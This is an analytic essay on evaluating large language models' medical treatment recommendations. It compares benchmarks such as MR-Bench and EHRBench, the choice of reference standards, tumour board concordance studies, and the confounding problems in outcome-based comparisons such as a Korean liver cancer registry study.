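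MR-Bench, the benchmark in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, includes more of the patient's record. It has 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, 250 from each of four periods. In its medication task, the model receives the diagnoses, the procedures, part of the prescription list and four extracts from the notes (present illness, past illnesses, allergies and drugs on admission). It has to pick the missing drug from eight options, and many of the wrong options are known to interact badly with the right one. A second task asks which procedures the patient needed. Both tasks use what the doctors did as the answer key, so a model loses points for choosing a reasonable alternative.

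| | MTSamples Replicate | EHRBench, treatment | MR-Bench, medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | A transcribed report | A few coded events | Diagnoses, procedures, some prescriptions, four extracts from notes |
| How it answers | Free text | One of four to six options | One or more of eight options |
| Reference standard | A written plan | A treatment the patient received and abstracts support | The drugs the patient received |
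| Best score | Not given separately here | 80.5% (GPT-5) | 55.0% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

A few other benchmarks also cover treatment. *CliBench* (2024) asks models to name procedures and order laboratory tests for MIMIC-IV patients. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) uses MIMIC-III for five tasks, including choosing a patient's discharge drugs, and withholds whatever the doctors learned later. MedR-Bench, which Warner and colleagues describe, has 496 treatment cases, but they come from published case reports, which doctors tend to write about unusual patients. The NOHARM study by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues scored full management plans, but for only 100 consultations. Only a handful of tests provide evidence on treatment from ordinary records, and several of them use data from the same Boston hospital.

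### Comparing like with like

GPT-5 scored 80.5% on EHRBench's treatment questions and 54.4% on MR-Bench's medication questions, although both tests use MIMIC-IV records and neither uses exam questions. The tests differ in how tempting the wrong options are, how many options can be right, and how often a guess succeeds. Guessing gets between a sixth and a quarter of EHRBench's questions right. MR-Bench's questions have eight options, one or more of which can be right, so there are 255 possible selections. If MR-Bench requires exactly the right set, a random selection succeeds about 0.4% of the time.

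Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 benchmarks and found that leading models score 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge but 45% to 69% on tests of practice. They judged the metrics too different to pool but still treat the difference between the two ranges as a measured gap in competence, so the same caution applies here. The practice range runs from 45.8% on DiagnosisArena, a set of diagnostic cases, to 69.7% on MedAgentBench, where models carry out tasks in a simulated record system. It also includes a score of 60% on HealthBench, whose conversations come with no patient record.

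HealthBench scores also depend on which model marks the answers. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, the same answers from a small Qwen model scored 24.7% when GPT-4.1 marked them and 42.0% when GPT-4.1-mini did. Because changing the marker can move a score by 17 points, a gap of 20 or 30 points between two tests that are marked differently is hard to interpret.

A fair comparison would keep the model, patients, question, answer options and marking the same, and change only how the facts reach the model. For example, a model could choose among the same four drugs for the same patient after reading a paragraph of relevant facts, then the notes from one visit, then the whole record. The fall in accuracy from the first condition to the last would measure how much accuracy the model loses when it has to find and use the facts in a full record. Testing doctors on the same record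 would show how much of the remaining error comes from the difficulty of the case. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) changes several things at once, because its seven tasks range from multiple-choice exam questions to treatment plans for real cases, and the later tasks also require free text and add medical images.

Lower scores on records also don't settle the ranking claim, since every model could lose 30 points and keep its rank. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* gives MedQA and MR-Bench scores for the same 19 small open models, which allows a rough check. The overall rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.53, close to the 0.59 that Kim and Yoon found. It is 0.53 for procedures and 0.33 for medication, but with only 19 models, many of them variants of one another, that difference could be chance. A small model's MedQA score still seems to help somewhat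 in guessing its rank on record-based questions, even though its score there will be far lower.

The same table of results shows that fine-tuning on medical text can help as well as hurt. All nine fine-tuned models that started from Llama did better than their base model on MR-Bench, by 23% to 52%. Of the three that started from Qwen, which was already much better at the task, two got worse and one barely improved. Medical fine-tuning may mostly help models that start out weak.

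### Answer options as cues

Models may score highly on exams partly because the answer options reveal the answer. A model may recognise the right option among four without being able to produce it unprompted, and real patient records don't come with a list of options.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. A model that works out the answer should still select the correct option after this change. All six models did worse on the altered questions. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for o3-mini, 37 for GPT-4o and 38 for Llama 3.3.

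The experiment holds the patient, the facts and the number of options fixed, which makes it much more informative than a comparison between two benchmarks. But the altered question may also be harder for reasons unrelated to cues. Choosing "none" requires being sure that three other answers are wrong, when being fairly sure of one answer is enough to pick it from a list, so doctors might lose points too. The two reasoning models lost the least, so newer models, which nearly all reason at length, may depend less on the options.

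Average accuracy on EHRBench fell from 62.3% with four answer options to 56.7% with five and 52.0% with six. Part of this drop is due to fewer lucky guesses. A model that knows a share p of the answers and guesses the rest among k options scores p + (1 − p)/k. A score of 62.3% with four options gives a p of about 0.50, which predicts 58.1% with six. Guessing therefore explains about four of the ten points lost, and the extra wrong options probably misled the models in most of the other cases. The six-option set may also contain slightly different questions, because some cases had too few wrong options left after filtering. Accuracy would presumably fall further without a list of options, though free-text answers are harder to mark.

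### Facts supplied and facts to find

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) points out that most record-based tests are limited because they give the model patient information that has already been selected, cleaned or retrieved. In MR-Bench, for example, GPT-4o pulled the four extracts from the notes, so the tested models did not have to do this themselves.

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager et al., 2024) was the first well-known attempt to separate gathering the findings from making the diagnosis. It used the records of 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients with abdominal pain who had one of four conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis or pancreatitis. In one version, the model received all the findings at once. In the other, it started with the patient's history and had to request the physical examination,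 laboratory tests and scans before naming the diagnosis. The patients and the scoring were the same in both versions. Every model tested both ways scored more than ten percentage points lower when it had to request the findings. The models did worse than doctors even when given all the findings, and they often failed to recommend the treatment that guidelines call for.

Those models were descendants of Llama 2, which came out in 2023, so their scores are out of date, but *EHR-R1* (2025) still uses the four-disease test. Gong and colleagues cite a study that found a similar effect in conversation. Diagnostic accuracy was 82% when models read a written case and 62.7% when they had to get the same kind of information from a patient over several turns.

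*ObGynLongBench* (2026) makes a more recent comparison, using pregnancy records from a single hospital with notes in Chinese. The models answered multiple-choice questions about care using either the relevant evidence alone, the record of the visit, or the patient's whole history. They did well with the evidence alone and worse with either kind of record. The question format stayed the same, so neither word overlap nor guessing can explain the drop. The models evidently have enough medical knowledge to answer but fail to use what is in the record. MedQA does not test the ability to use a record, which is consistent with the low correlation (0.28) that Kim and Yoon found between MedQA scores and information extraction.

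Newer models seem better at looking for facts. In *ObGynLongBench*, models that searched the record did better than models that received it in other ways. Hager and colleagues compared searching with having a ready-made set of findings, so the two results don't conflict. The *ObGynLongBench* result suggests that a hospital should test a model with the search tools it will have in practice, because a test that pastes the entire record into the prompt could underrate the model.

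### Long and untidy records

In *ObGynLongBench*, the gap between scores with the relevant evidence supplied and scores with the full record grew as the evidence became longer and more complex. This is some evidence that length itself lowers scores, but patients with long records are usually sicker, and their decisions may be harder for anyone. Adding irrelevant old visits to a short record would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, because the record would grow while the right answer stayed the same. In nearly the reverse experiment, Hager and colleagues withheld some of a patient's test results and found that their models sometimes did better. Xie and colleagues varied the number of background events in their questions and saw the same overall trends, but a few extra coded events add much less material than ten years of notes.

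The abbreviations and non-standard expressions in real notes may contribute to the low scores on BRIDGE, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the other causes. Wu, Gu and colleagues criticise exam questions for leaving such language out, but BRIDGE's averages cannot separate its effect from everything else that makes a task hard. *ObGynLongBench* mentions the handling of abbreviations as something that may have affected its results, without measuring it. EHRBench avoids the problem by using codes, and MR-Bench mostly avoids it by having GPT-4o tidy the records.

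One comparison in BRIDGE shows how to isolate the effect of language. Two of its tasks use the same clinical statements, one in the original English and the other in a Russian translation, and every model did better in English. Researchers could test the effect of abbreviations the same way, by giving models each note as the doctor wrote it and again with every abbreviation spelled out. To test the effect of contradictions, they could add "no known allergies" to the records of patients whose other notes mention a penicillin allergy, and count how often the model then recommends penicillin.

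Errors in the reference answers can look like errors by the model. Bedi, Cui and colleagues found that in one of their benchmarks, which uses radiology reports, some reference answers contained facts from parts of the record that the models never received, so no model could have given those answers in full. Removing the doubtful items did not change the ranking of the models.

### Unprocessed emergency records

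Brodeur and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Science*, found that untidy records alone did not make a good model do badly. They tested a reasoning model from OpenAI's o1 series on unedited records from a Boston emergency department, where staff write notes in a hurry and know little about the patient. The model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the information available at three moments: at triage, after the emergency doctor's first assessment, and on admission to the hospital. Two other physicians, who did not know who or what had written the lists, scored them for how close they came to the true diagnosis.

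At triage, the model named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for about two thirds of the patients, while the physicians did so for about half. The difference shrank by admission, when both had more information, but the model still did at least as well.

Unlike BRIDGE and MR-Bench, this study includes a human score on the same records with the same marking. The model's score of two thirds is well below exam scores in the nineties, but comparing it with the physicians' score suggests that the task was hard and the model did well. The 55% on MR-Bench's medication questions could also be a good score on a hard task, but nobody has reported how often a second doctor, given the same extracts, would pick the drugs that the first one prescribed.

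The comparison was not entirely fair to the physicians, who had only the text and would normally see and question the patient. The sample was small, with fewer than 100 patients from one hospital, and the scores depend on physicians' judgment, which is an imperfect standard.

Brodeur and colleagues scored only diagnosis in the emergency part of their study. They tested management separately, on five written cases graded with a points scheme, and the model did far better than physicians, including those who could consult GPT-4. Those cases laid out the relevant facts, as an exam question does. A model could do well on both parts and still recommend the wrong drug from a raw record, for instance by correctly identifying a patient's pneumonia but missing the note about a penicillin allergy.

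## Choosing what counts as a good recommendation

Penicillin is a bad recommendation by any standard for a patient with a documented penicillin allergy. Most recommendations are harder to judge, and their score depends on the reference standard they are compared with. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the choice of reference standard among the basic questions of any evaluation, along with the research question and the sample size. For treatment, the four main candidates are a guideline or drug label, expert opinion, the treatment the patient received, and the patient's outcome.

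Researchers rarely judge a language model's treatment recommendations by what happened to real patients. Kaul and Khurshid started from a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 nominally concerned treatment. Of these, 702 (89%) relied on guidelines or human opinion, and 51 relied on real patients' outcomes. They also looked for benchmarks that focused on treatment and that other researchers could rerun automatically. They found 180, of which 16 used real outcomes. All 16 took the outcomes from observational data, such as health records, rather than from randomized trials.

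A language model sorted the 789 studies from their titles and abstracts before people checked the results, so some counts may be slightly off. There was also no separate category for studies that judged recommendations against the treatment the patient received, so these were presumably counted as opinion.

### Guidelines and drug labels

A clinical guideline is a consensus statement, usually from a professional society or health agency, on how to diagnose and treat a condition. Guidelines are an inexpensive standard because one document covers thousands of patients. Drug labels cost even less to use because they are free and in the public domain. RxQA and TreatmentPC are benchmarks of treatment questions generated largely from drug labels, and a language model checked the answers against those labels.

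Kaul and Khurshid found a case in which this kind of check approves a wrong answer. It comes from a published report on a 28-year-old woman who was admitted to hospital nine times in a year for acute pancreatitis. She did not drink and had no family history of the disease. Genetic testing found a variant of unknown significance in one copy of her CFTR gene, the gene that is faulty in cystic fibrosis. Her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that acts on the protein this gene encodes, and the pancreatitis resolved. The question is how useful ivacaftor would be for her, and the options are contraindicated, effective with high certainty, effective with low certainty, or ineffective. Kaul and Khurshid's answer is "effective, with low certainty".

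RxQA's automated check has two main steps. First, a model uses the label to check whether a proposed answer to the question is correct. Then it checks whether any other option could also be correct. Kaul and Khurshid proposed the answer "ineffective", and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model that RxQA's developers had used, approved it at both steps. Two newer Gemini models made the same mistake. The explanation from Gemini 1.5 Flash was that the label does not list the patient's variant or her condition, so the drug "would be ineffective". But the omission does not show that the drug is ineffective, because a label lists the uses for which a company may market the drug, and in some fields 30% to 80% of all use is for something else.

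When Kaul and Khurshid attached the case report, Gemini chose the right answer. It still chose "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol. They conclude that the problem was the label, not the model's reasoning. This is mostly convincing, although the attached report described the same patient as the question, which made the right answer easy to find. A single recovery is also weak evidence that a drug works, as the phrase "low certainty" indicates. Pharmacists review RxQA's questions after the automated check, so they might have caught this one, but TreatmentPC has no such review. The example shows that a label-based check can pass a wrong answer, but not how often this happens.

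Guidelines cover more ground than labels, but they are written for typical patients. Kaul and Khurshid's second case is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, an irregular heart rhythm, swollen feet and low potassium, who often did not take her pills. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and the diuretic she took to treat it, furosemide, was making her potassium deficiency worse. This is a prescribing cascade, in which doctors mistake a drug's side effect for a disease and prescribe another drug to treat it. Her physician replaced the diltiazem, lowered the furosemide dose and switched another drug to a once-daily form. Her heart condition and the swelling both improved.

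Given the same facts, OpenEvidence produced a plan labeled "guideline-directed". The plan doubled the furosemide, to 80 mg a day or more, and added several drugs. Each step is standard for a patient with a weak heart and fluid retention, so a scorer using the guideline as a checklist would probably have preferred this plan to the one that worked.

The case is weaker evidence against guidelines than Kaul and Khurshid suggest. Their appendix includes an answer from ChatGPT for Clinicians, which also relied on guidelines and labels. That answer missed the cascade and did not recommend lowering the furosemide dose. But it recommended stopping or tapering diltiazem, because the drug can worsen heart failure when the heart pumps weakly, and it warned against raising the diuretic dose without supervision. Stopping diltiazem removes the cause of the swelling. So at least part of the fault lay in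 how OpenEvidence applied the guidelines.

Applying a guideline to a patient takes judgment, and sometimes the guideline leaves the choice open. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) had a surgeon write down what German guidelines recommended for 30 patients who had just had cancer surgery. GPT-5.4, given the guidelines, fully matched the surgeon's answer for 21 patients. The hospital's tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a plan for each cancer patient, also fully matched it for 21. Of the model's 90 individual runs, 14 departed from the guideline in a major way, and six of those 14 concerned further treatment that the guideline makes optional.

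A model's guideline score means little without the doctors' score on the same patients. A score of 70% is less worrying if the specialists also scored 70%. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which only 55% to 60% of actual care followed guidelines. Some of the rest is bad care, and some is a sensible response to a frail patient or one who refuses chemotherapy. The two can't be told apart from the guideline alone.

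In Krollmann and colleagues' study, the model and the board both matched the guideline for 17 patients and both departed from it for 5. The researchers take this overlap as a sign that the same difficult cases cause both to depart from it. That is plausible, but with 30 patients the overlap could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08, Fisher's exact test).

Defenders of guidelines can reply that many guideline recommendations rest on randomized trials. A model that matches one of these recommendations chooses the treatment that worked best on average in a large group of patients, and that result is much better evidence than one woman's recovery on ivacaftor. Kaul and Khurshid accept the value of trials and want researchers to score models directly on trial results, but they object that guidelines simplify the evidence and go out of date. In another of their examples, OpenEvidence based its advice on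 a 2018 cholesterol guideline and ignored a newer blood test in the patient's results. The patient was also three years too young for the rule OpenEvidence applied.

This reply is more convincing for some recommendations than for others, because guideline panels also make recommendations when there are few or no trials. A scorer can record the strength of the evidence behind each recommendation and report results for the well-supported ones separately.

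### Expert opinion

Experts can judge a recommendation that no guideline covers, accept more than one good answer, and distinguish an unusual but harmless choice from a dangerous mistake. But they are expensive, and the NOHARM study used thousands of physicians' ratings. HealthBench is cheaper to run because GPT-4.1 applies physicians' criteria to each new answer. HealthBench tested GPT-4.1 against physicians and reported "clinician-level agreement".

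Kaul and Khurshid use the developers' own data to show that this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. On 5,105 items, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors.

| GPT-4.1 | The two clinicians | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Free of errors | Both say free of errors | 3,175 |
| Free of errors | Disagree with each other | 1,050 |
| Free of errors | Both say it has errors | 246 |
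| Has errors | Both say free of errors | 221 |
| Has errors | Disagree with each other | 208 |
| Has errors | Both say it has errors | 205 |

All three agree on 3,175 + 205 = 3,380 items, or 66.2%. Suppose they are right about all of these. If GPT-4.1 is wrong about all the remaining items, its accuracy is 66.2% and the clinicians' is 87.7%. If it is right about all the remaining items, its accuracy is 100% and the clinicians' is 78.5%. The counts in the table are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell whether GPT-4.1 is much worse than the clinicians or much better.

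Both extremes are unlikely. For an accuracy of 66.2%, GPT-4.1 would have to be wrong on all 1,258 items where the clinicians split, even though one of them agreed with it every time. A reader who trusts the clinicians wherever they agree can narrow the range to between 66% and 91%, depending on how GPT-4.1 did on the split items, but that is still too wide to be useful. Accuracy could also be below 66%, since all three could make the same mistake. Checking a sample of the disputed answers against the medical literature would be more informative than collecting more opinions of the same kind.

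The clinicians disagreed with each other on a quarter of the items, even though these were questions of fact. They would probably disagree at least as often about which treatment is best. Doctors see how a patient does after the treatment they chose but never how the same patient would have done after a different one, so even long experience teaches them less about the alternatives than one might think.

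Opinion may also be less independent of guidelines than it looks. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a newer version with 1,135 criteria from clinicians. Excluding criteria about matters such as formatting, they found that about 86% had direct support in a guideline or similar document. They contrast this with the 55% to 60% of care that follows guidelines in practice, and suggest that doctors defer to official documents when they grade in the abstract. The two percentages measure different things, since a doctor may agree with a guideline but not follow it because the patient refuses or the clinic is busy. Still, the 86% suggests that a study using both standards does not have two fully independent checks.

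### The treatment the patient received

The easiest standard to apply to a real patient is the treatment the doctors gave, because it is already in the record. Agreement between the model's recommendation and that treatment is called concordance. Concordance can show whether a model would fit in with a hospital's practice, but it cannot show that a model is better than the doctors. If doctors choose the best treatment for 80% of patients, a perfect model would have a concordance of only 80%, while a model that copied all the doctors' choices, including their mistakes, would have 100%.

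Most of the evidence concerns tumour board decisions, which may differ from the treatment given. In one liver cancer case, a board chose surgery and ChatGPT suggested treating the tumour through its artery. The patient later received the arterial treatment. ChatGPT's suggestion was therefore correct only if the standard is the treatment given rather than the board's decision.

*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies with 3,845 cases. For breast cancer alone, agreement ranged from 16% to 94%. Better models explain only part of this range. Only four of the studies separated minor disagreements from clinically significant ones, so in the others a small change in dose could count the same as a missed operation. In 14 studies, the assessors knew which recommendation came from the model.

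Five more studies help explain why the figures vary so much. In Palermo, *PHENO-RAG* (Celsa, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 489 clinical notes about liver cancer. The arterial treatment case comes from *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026), an Aachen study of 50 cases of bile duct cancer and 50 of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer. *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied pancreatic cancer, and *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) covered both pancreatic and bile duct cancers. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) ran two small models alongside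 a working tumor board for 17 patients.

The last column of the table gives the agreement that a model would reach by always recommending the doctors' most common choice.

| Study | Cases | What had to match | Agreement | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsa and colleagues | 489 | One of seven options | 86.5% (best set-up) | 31% |
| Palzer and colleagues, bile duct | 50 | Type of treatment, or more tests | 80% (ChatGPT), 56% (Claude) | 56% |
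| Palzer and colleagues, hepatocellular | 50 | Type of treatment, or more tests | 66% (ChatGPT), 38% (Claude) | 20% |
| Liu and colleagues | 125 | One of five broad options | 95.2% | Not reported |
| Jo and colleagues | 107 | One of five broad options | 48.6% to 72.9% (four models) | 72% |
| Buhr and colleagues | 17 | Curative or palliative aim | 94% and 59% (two models) | 88% |
| Buhr and colleagues | 17 | First-line treatment | 35% and 41% (same two models) | Not reported |

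### What moves the agreement figure

Broad treatment categories raise agreement. In Buhr and colleagues' study, the model gemma-3-12b matched the board on whether to aim for a cure in 16 of 17 patients, but on the first-line treatment in only 6. The ranking of the two models also reversed between these measures, although with so few patients, their ranking on first-line treatment depends on a single case. Liu and colleagues describe their 95.2% agreement as an upper bound. Their categories ignore which drugs to give and in what order, and the stage of a pancreatic cancer largely determines the broad category. They did not test a simple decision rule, which might have scored about as well as the model.

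Agreement also rises when one answer dominates. The board in Jo and colleagues' study chose chemotherapy for 77 of 107 patients, so a program that always printed "chemotherapy" would have scored 72.0%. The best of the four models scored 72.9% with its first answers, which is one patient more. Cohen's kappa corrects for this problem:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side picks each option. For the program that always answers "chemotherapy", p_o and p_e are both 0.72, so kappa is zero. In Palzer and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's raw agreement was 14 points higher for bile duct cancer than for hepatocellular carcinoma, but the kappas were closer, at 0.69 and 0.60. Chance alone would have produced about 36% agreement on the bile duct cases and 14% on the others, where the board's choices were more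 varied.

Agreement with a tumour board also depends on which patients a study includes. Liu and colleagues used only 125 of the board's 269 patients, because the rest had incomplete information. They have no data on the other 144, but if the model had matched the board on 70% of them, overall agreement would have been 82%. Jo and colleagues used the same number of categories but took consecutive cases, excluding only six, and found much lower agreement. Konzmann and colleagues' review also found higher agreement in studies that had excluded complicated patients, for whom a hospital most needs a tumour board.

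The information given to the model had the largest effect in these studies. Given only the raw notes, GPT-oss-120B matched the Palermo doctors in 28.8% of cases, slightly less often than if it had always recommended systemic (whole-body) drug treatment. Ten example cases from the same hospital raised this to 43.4%, and passages from a guideline and a published treatment framework raised it to 55.0%. When Celsa and colleagues also replaced each raw note with a list of its key facts, agreement reached 86.5%. The patients, the model and the doctors' decisions were the same throughout.

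The 86.5% partly measures how well the model learned local habits. The model was given examples of what this hospital does, and the hospital's doctors based their decisions on factors from the same framework the model read. Only 63 cases went to the tumour board, so the standard was mostly individual clinicians' decisions. None of this is a flaw if the goal is to predict what Palermo will do, but the figure gives little evidence of how well the model would do at another hospital, or of whether Palermo's choices were right.

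Models are also harder to compare when they receive different information. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* reports that Gemini 2.5 with guidelines agreed with the board more often than MedGemma, a medical model, did without them. The higher agreement could be due to the model, the guidelines, or both.

Low agreement sometimes reflects caution rather than poor judgment. Claude matched the Aachen board on only 56% of bile duct cases, but in 19 of its 22 disagreements it had asked for more tests before choosing a treatment. When it did name a treatment, it matched the board in 25 of 28 cases (89%), compared with 38 of 45 (84%) for ChatGPT. This doesn't show that Claude is the better model, because it may have named treatments only in the easier cases. But 19 of the 50 patients had no tissue diagnosis, and the models saw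 a registration form while the board could look at the scans, so asking for a biopsy was not a serious mistake.

Disagreement can mean that the doctors missed something. In one of Buhr and colleagues' cases, a model pointed out a finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up, and the board changed its recommendation. Jo and colleagues found that all four models were more likely to disagree with the board when the board was unsure, although this finding is based on few cases. A study that reports only the percentage of agreement leaves out this information. Specialists could recover much of it by reviewing the disagreements without knowing which recommendations came from the model and which from the board.

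### The patient's outcome

Of the four standards, only patient outcomes directly measure whether treatment achieves its goal, and only they could show that a model is better than the doctors and the guidelines. But outcomes take months or years to appear, and they can mislead in several ways.

Outcomes depend partly on luck, so a good recommendation can still end badly. Palzer and colleagues followed up four bile duct cancer patients who had surgery on the board's advice, although ChatGPT had advised against it or recommended more tests first. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in two patients, who are both alive. The other two turned out to be inoperable once surgery had begun, and both have since died. Scoring by outcome would count two of the board's four recommendations as wrong. But all four may have been reasonable given what the board knew, because an operation with a fair chance of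 curing an otherwise fatal cancer can be worth attempting even though it often fails. Four patients are also far too few to show whether the board's policy or ChatGPT's is better.

Luck averages out only over a large number of patients. If one treatment succeeds in 60% of patients and another in 50%, a randomized comparison needs nearly 400 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two models takes more patients because the models will often agree. If they disagree about only a fifth of patients, and the same model chooses the better treatment each time, the difference in success rates shrinks from 10 points to 2, and each group needs close to 10,000 patients. Studying only the patients on whom the models disagree brings the number back to about 400 per group.

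The other main problem is that a patient's record shows the outcome of only the treatment they received. If the model recommended something else, nobody knows how that patient would have fared. Researchers can compare patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation with those whose treatment did not, as a Korean study of a liver cancer registry did. But doctors choose treatments partly according to how ill the patient is, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Including more patients does not reduce this bias, which is called confounding by indication. A trial in live care, like one in Kenyan clinics, can avoid it by assigning the model's help at random.

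A laboratory value is a quick outcome to measure, but it can improve without the patient living longer or feeling better. Kaul and Khurshid give a similar example from colonoscopy, where software that finds as many polyps as possible will also find many that grow too slowly ever to cause harm. Measuring survival avoids this problem but leaves out pain, side effects and whether the patient could go home.

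### Which standard suits which question

| Question | Best standard | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model follow accepted practice? | The guideline in force on the day of the decision | How often doctors followed it for the same patients |
| Does it suggest anything dangerous or leave out anything essential? | Several specialists who do not know the source | How often the specialists agreed with each other |
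| Would it fit in with how this hospital treats patients? | The treatment given | The score from always giving the most common answer |
| Would patients do better? | Outcomes that matter to patients | How similar the compared groups were at the start |

A hospital deciding whether to let doctors consult a model may need only the first two rows. Kaul and Khurshid accept that any medical AI in use must, in practice, agree with guidelines and clinicians. A model that often contradicts both would need very good evidence from outcomes before anyone should trust it.

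Testing whether exam scores predict treatment quality is more demanding. Exam writers and guideline panels draw on much the same literature, so a model that has learned it will do well on both tests. A high correlation between MedQA scores and guideline-based scores could therefore mean only that the two tests share a source. Scoring recommendations by whether they match the treatment given would penalize any model that had become better than the doctors. Using patient outcomes avoids both problems, but few studies could afford to collect them for every patient and every model. One compromise is to have blinded specialists score all the recommendations and to analyze outcomes only for patients about whom the models disagree.

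## Comparing outcomes of patients who did and did not get the recommended treatment

A patient's record shows the outcome of only the treatment given, so researchers who judge a model's recommendations by outcomes usually compare different patients. They give the model the records of past patients and ask it to recommend a treatment for each. A patient is "matched" if the doctors gave that treatment and "mismatched" if they gave something else. The researchers then compare survival in the two groups, usually with a hazard ratio, which is the death rate among matched patients divided by the death rate among mismatched patients. A ratio below 1 means that matched patients died at a lower rate. They also adjust for recorded differences between the groups, such as age and cancer stage.

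The method is older than today's language models. *DeepSurv* (2016), which describes a neural network for predicting survival, compares the median survival of a "Recommendation" and an "Anti-Recommendation" group. The method is cheap because the treatment and follow-up are already over, and it measures something patients care about. It is still rare in research on language models. Konzmann and colleagues reviewed 31 tumour board studies and describe only one that compared survival.

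In ordinary care, doctors choose treatments based on the patient's condition, so patients who got the model's recommended treatment differ from those who did not even before treatment begins (confounding by indication). If doctors chose between two treatments by tossing a coin, every patient would have the same chance of getting the recommended one. The two groups would then be equally ill on average, and the comparison would be fair.

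### A drug with no effect

Suppose a model recommends the same drug to 1,000 patients, and the drug has no effect. Half the patients have good liver function, and 40% of them survive. The other half have poor liver function, and 10% of them survive. Doctors give the drug to 20% of the patients with good liver function and 80% of the patients with poor liver function.

| | Good liver function | Poor liver function | All |
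|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug (matched) | 40 of 100 survive | 40 of 400 survive | 80 of 500 survive (16%) |
| Did not receive it (mismatched) | 160 of 400 survive | 10 of 100 survive | 170 of 500 survive (34%) |

The recommendation looks harmful because matched patients survive less than half as often as mismatched ones. If the doctors had given the drug to 80% of the patients with good liver function and 20% of the others, the same useless recommendation would look beneficial, with 34% of matched and 16% of mismatched patients surviving.

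The remedy is to compare patients with similar liver function. Among those with good function, 40% survive with or without the drug, and among those with poor function, 10% do. Statistical adjustment is a more elaborate version of this comparison, but it works only for traits in the record, and only as well as the record measures them. Suppose the record is right for 80% of patients with good liver function and 80% of those with poor function, while the doctors treating them always judge it correctly. Among patients recorded as having good function, 25% of the matched and 38% of the mismatched survive. Among those recorded as having poor function, the figures are 12% and 25%. Comparing patients within these recorded groups shrinks the gap only from 18 points to 13, even though the record is fairly accurate.

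Confounding can also hide a real benefit. In the original example, if the drug raised survival by five percentage points in both halves, 21% of matched patients would survive, still far below the 34% of mismatched patients.

### The Korean registry study

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, applied the method to 13,614 previously untreated patients from a national registry in Korea who were diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. The registry lists the size, number and spread of each patient's tumours, as well as their blood test results, general fitness, treatment and survival.

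In March 2025, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 a data file containing only the clinical details that guidelines use, such as tumour size, invasion of blood vessels, liver function and general fitness. They also supplied the American and European guidelines in force at the time of each diagnosis and stated when certain drugs became available in Korea. They asked each model to add a column naming the single best treatment for each patient. Two liver specialists then judged whether each recommendation was in the same category as the treatment the patient had received.

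The table shows the results by stage in the Barcelona system, which guidelines use to assign treatment. The adjusted hazard ratios come from a regression that includes the patients' recorded traits. The weighted ratios use inverse probability weighting, which counts some patients more heavily so that the matched and mismatched groups are similar on those traits.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
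|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose treatment matched | 31.1% | 32.7% | 26.8% |
| Early disease, adjusted hazard ratio | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Early disease, weighted | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Intermediate disease, adjusted | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Advanced disease, adjusted | 1.65 | 1.59 | 1.48 |
| Advanced disease, weighted | 1.51 | 1.52 | 1.46 |

Patients with early disease died at a lower rate if their treatment matched the model's recommendation than if it did not, but patients with advanced disease died at a much higher rate if it matched. Chance does not explain either result. For GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of death rates was 0.67 to 0.83 in early disease and 1.52 to 1.79 in advanced disease. The pattern was similar in each of three periods between 2008 and 2020. Taken at face value, it would mean doctors should follow these models' advice for early cancers but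 not for advanced ones.

### What a match meant at each stage

In early disease, most patients whose treatment matched GPT-4o's recommendation had surgery. GPT-4o and the doctors agreed on surgery for 964 patients. The lists of common disagreements suggest that GPT-4o recommended surgery almost only in early disease, so surgical patients probably made up about 84% of the 1,141 matched patients at that stage. In the mismatched group, at least 1,835 patients received another treatment when GPT-4o had recommended surgery. Most of them had ablation, which destroys the tumour with heat, or chemoembolization, which delivers chemotherapy through the tumour's artery and blocks its blood supply.

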